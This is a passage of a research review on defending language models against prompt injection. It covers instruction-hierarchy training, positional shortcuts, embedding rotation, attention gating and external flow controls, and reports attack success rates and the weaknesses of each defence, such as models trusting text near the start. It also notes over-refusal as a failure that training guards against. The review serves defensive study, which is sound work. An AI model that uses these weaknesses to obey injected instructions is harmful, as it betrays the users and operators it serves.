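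Shilov and colleagues found a related failure in a much larger model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is Llama 3.3 70B after SecAlign training. They gave it MMLU questions, each preceded by five worked examples. When the examples and the question were in one message, the model often answered one of the examples instead, and its accuracy was 28.4%, compared with 82.8% for the original Llama. Its accuracy was 81.7% when each example had its own pair of user and assistant messages, so it hadn't lost its knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, a single worked example lowered the model's accuracy from 92.2% to 2.0%.

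The same model also had trouble switching to a new task during a conversation. Shilov and colleagues wrote 100 three-turn conversations with a separate task in each turn. When the second turn included data to work on, the model completed 43% of the tasks in that turn, while the original Llama completed nearly all of them. In one conversation, the user asked about Thai food and then asked for instructions for making chocolate chip cookies, but the model wrote a recipe for Pad Thai. In the third turn, the user asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, and the model returned to Pad Thai.

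This is close to the opposite of nearest-neighbour bias, in which the model drops the earlier task. Shilov and colleagues suspect the cause is training on a narrow set of single-turn examples. They consider the failure avoidable and expect that more varied examples would reduce it.

### Privileging text near the start

Wang and colleagues studied which shortcuts models learn when trained to tell system text from user text. They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. In the test, a system message restricted what the model could help with, and the user asked for something outside those limits. They then added a line lifting the restrictions, either to the user message, where the model should ignore it, or to the system message, where it comes from the operator.

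The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the line was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message, compared with 100% and 74% for the original model. Fine-tuning therefore made the model less sensitive to role. It had probably learned to recognise the wording of such lines, whoever sent them.

To rule out that kind of learning, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 2,300 harmless examples and kept the attacks for testing. In each example, the user's text could be read as either data or a request. In one, the researchers used the system message to ask whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The desired reply was "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the user's question.

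Llama's first shortcut was to rely on the type of task. Its replies barely changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of hijacking attempts it resisted, in a set from the online game Tensor Trust, from 33% to 72%.

The model trained on swapped examples depended on position. It became much more likely to follow the user's text when general sentences, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, came before the key instruction in the system message. The same sentences had a much smaller effect when they came after the key instruction. In a simplified test, the model had to follow an instruction in the system message to check for a password and answer yes or no. Its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first few added sentences.

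Those sentences were instructions too, so their content could have caused the drop. The researchers ran two more tests to isolate the effect of distance. One inserted empty filler, such as line breaks, before the key instruction. The other left the text unchanged but raised the key instruction's position numbers, which the network uses to determine the order of tokens and the distances between them. This made the instruction seem further from the start. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the key instruction as an instruction as the distance grew.

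The second test is unusually good evidence of a positional effect because the words and separators stayed the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gave special authority to the text closest to the start and treated everything after it, including the rest of the system message, much like user text.

Their remedy also uses position numbers. It leaves a gap of size d between the system message and the user message. If the last system token is number k, the first user token becomes k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. For example, if the system part ends at 8 and d is 512, the user part starts at 521. The numbers within each part still rise by one at a time. The researchers fine-tuned the models with this numbering, using a gap of 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted after training on the original examples, without the swapped ones:

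| Attacks | Llama 3, normal numbering | Llama 3, gap | Gemma 2, normal numbering | Gemma 2, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped in most cases where there was room to improve, although Llama did slightly worse on one set. After training with the swapped examples, the gap also made both models less sensitive to text inserted before the key instruction. It had little effect on ordinary use. Without an attack, Llama checked passwords with 98% accuracy under normal numbering and 96% or 97% with a gap, depending on the gap's size. Training the model to represent the role delimiters more distinctly made much less difference.

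Changing the training data was at least as effective against the hardest attacks. When trained on swapped examples with normal numbering, Llama resisted 96% of Tensor Trust extraction attempts and 72% of hijacking attempts, compared with 62% and 37% with the gap alone.

The gap also makes position a clearer sign of role, rather than teaching a model to disregard position. The system message always came first in these experiments, so the results don't show how the models would treat a trusted instruction that came after the untrusted text.

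### Newer training on instruction hierarchies

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini the instruction hierarchy. Each training task has a higher-priority message, a short program that grades the reply, and an empty slot for a lower-priority message. A second model fills the slot with an attack. It tests attacks on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them based on the results, so the attacks get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves.

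A model could do well on most of these tasks by refusing anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, the dataset includes harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing one counts as a failure. When the researchers left out these tasks, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

Training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of prompt injections the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Paid human attackers, who could refine their attempts, succeeded in 36.2% of cases against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages didn't change. On ordinary chat requests, the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

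The paper doesn't report any test that varied the order of the messages. Its four sample tasks all put the privileged message first and the slot for the attack after it. The researchers did test the sandwich defence, which made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. Adding defences to the trained model brought smaller gains in robustness and larger losses in capability, and some of them made it less robust. But a sandwich keeps the first copy of the instruction in place, so testing it can't show what would happen if the only copy came last.

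In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (October 2026) distinguish goals, which state what to accomplish, from constraints, which restrict how to do it. "Summarise this paper" is a goal, and "in exactly three bullets" is a constraint. They found that IH-Challenge and a similar dataset from NVIDIA contained conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

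To fill the gap, the researchers wrote examples in which the system and user messages each ask the model to process the other. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user message inside XML tags, while the user message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct reply is the user's instruction inside XML tags, and the incorrect reply is the system's instruction with its case swapped. The researchers used 99 text-processing instructions, which give 99 × 98 = 9,702 ordered pairs, and a program computed both replies for each pair. They removed 158 pairs in which either reply was empty or the two were identical, then trained the models on the remaining 9,544 with DPO.

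They measured success with a conflict resistance rate, which is a model's score with a conflict divided by its score without one. A model that scores 60% with a conflict and 80% without one has a rate of 75%. On four benchmarks with quite different tasks, the average rate rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. Adding the new examples to part of the NVIDIA dataset raised the rate by 18.0 and 10.5 points, respectively, compared with training on that part alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to defeat the trained models.

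Every pair of instructions appears twice, with the roles reversed the second time. This prevents a model from relying on the type of task, a shortcut Wang and colleagues had found. A model could still rely on position, because the system message comes first in both versions. If it always applied the first instruction to the second message, it would give the right reply to all 9,544 examples. The benchmarks cover conflicts between several pairs of roles, in six languages, but the study doesn't compare different message orders.

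So neither study establishes how much of the improvement comes from recognising roles and how much from recognising positions. Hierarchy training doesn't have to produce a preference for the start. The gpt-oss models had such training, yet they followed a developer's policy more often when it came last. Developers could test for the shortcut and discourage it, as IH-Challenge discourages needless refusals, by adding examples in which the privileged message comes last. A model that always obeys the first message would fail these examples. Some chat templates reject a late system message, but a user's request can follow a tool result in any template that supports tools.

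### Marking the source inside the network

With ordinary role separators, a model has to infer from a few tokens at the start of a message how to treat every word that follows. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) proposed marking every data token instead. A network first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. If the token belongs to the data, ASIDE groups these numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

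The rotated embedding is the same length as the original but at right angles to it, so the network can distinguish an instruction word from the same word in the data at the first layer. The software selects which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't change the selection by imitating a delimiter. The rotation is the same wherever the text appears in the prompt.

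The researchers fine-tuned six open models with this change on ordinary instruction data that contained no attacks, and compared them with models that had the same training but relied on delimiters and a written explanation of which part was data. On BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% for text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% for coding tasks. On two sets of attacks from the StruQ work, the averages fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. But on the second set, the success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

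To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers removed it from only the injected words. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often, though the words and their position hadn't changed. This is direct evidence that marking the source inside the network affects which instructions the model follows.

Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on single-turn prompts. When Shilov and colleagues adapted it to gpt-oss-20b, the model could hardly use tools and completed 9% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 66% for the unmodified model. None of the attacks succeeded, but most injected instructions also require tool use.

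Shilov and colleagues' own method, Heads of Security, changes attention instead of embeddings. The software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Each attention head then learns a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale its attention to each kind of token. If Gⱼ is the gate for token j, the softmax formula becomes

wⱼ = Gⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ Gₖ exp(sₖ)

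Suppose a head gives 45% of its attention to the user's request, 45% to an injected instruction and 10% to template tokens, and these shares are multiplied by gates of 1, 0.1 and 0.9. The results are 0.45, 0.045 and 0.09. After rescaling to sum to one, the request gets 77%, the injection 8% and the template 15%. Other heads can keep their gates for untrusted text open, so the model can still summarise a web page.

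For Llama 3.3 70B, the gates have 46,080 trainable numbers, while SecAlign adjusts 349 million. Both methods use the same kind of training pairs, but a gate depends on a token's label and not on its position, so the gates can't directly learn to favour whatever comes first. In the MMLU test with five worked examples in one message, Llama scored 82.4% with gates, compared with 82.8% for the original model and 28.4% with SecAlign. This supports the view that SecAlign's failure came from a shortcut that its training data allowed but didn't require.

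The gates also withstood stronger attacks. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections, then recorded the highest success rate any version achieved. Against gpt-oss-20b, that rate was 97% with no defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with gates. Against Llama, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%.

An attacker with access to the model's internal weights did much better. The attacker needed roughly three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the gated gpt-oss-20b as against the other versions. But on one benchmark, when the attacker used all the computation allowed, 90% of attacks on the gated model worked, compared with 95% on the undefended model.

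Strict separation also has drawbacks. On AgentDyn, where outside text can contain legitimate instructions, the gated Llama completed 18.3% of tasks without an attack, down from 33.7%. A plausible reason is that a model that ignores every instruction in a tool result also ignores the useful ones. The gates also made gpt-oss-20b less likely to warn about injections. When asked to summarise emails and flag injected instructions, it flagged 3.1% of those instructions with gates and 11.0% without.

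Neither design specifies which of two trusted instructions a model should follow. If a user sends two requests in successive messages, both have the same label, so any positional bias in the original model would probably remain.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

All of these methods try to change which instruction the model follows. Another approach limits the consequences when the model follows the wrong one. Zverev and colleagues mention two examples, CaMeL and FIDES, which work outside the model to control the flow of instructions and data.

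For example, a user asks an assistant to read the beekeeping page and email a summary to a colleague called Ana. Before the model reads the page, the software works out from the request alone that the task needs three steps: open the page, summarise it and send the summary to Ana. If the page contains an instruction to email someone else, the model may well try to follow it. The software blocks the email because the address didn't come from the user, so the instruction's position on the page makes no difference.

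Position can still affect the risk that remains. Suppose a model follows an injection 10% of the time and the software blocks 95% of the resulting actions. The injection then has its intended effect in 0.5% of cases. If an attacker finds a position where the model follows the injection 15% of the time, and the software still blocks 95% of the resulting actions, the figure rises to 0.75%. The relative increase is the same as without the software, but the absolute increase is 0.25 percentage points instead of 5.

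Another model can also do the check. In their tests with human attackers, Guo and colleagues had a second copy of the trained GPT-5-Mini look for violations of the hierarchy in each reply, which lowered the attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. Unlike a fixed rule about email addresses, this check depends on a language model's judgement, and that model also reads the attacker's text.

Fixed rules work best when the software can tell in advance which actions a task needs. They don't stop an injection from distorting the summary Ana receives, since the user asked for a summary to be sent to her. They are also harder to write for open-ended work. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, where the agent may have to follow instructions it finds in outside text. The agent can't do its job if the rules forbid this, but if they allow it, safety again depends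 on which instructions the model follows.
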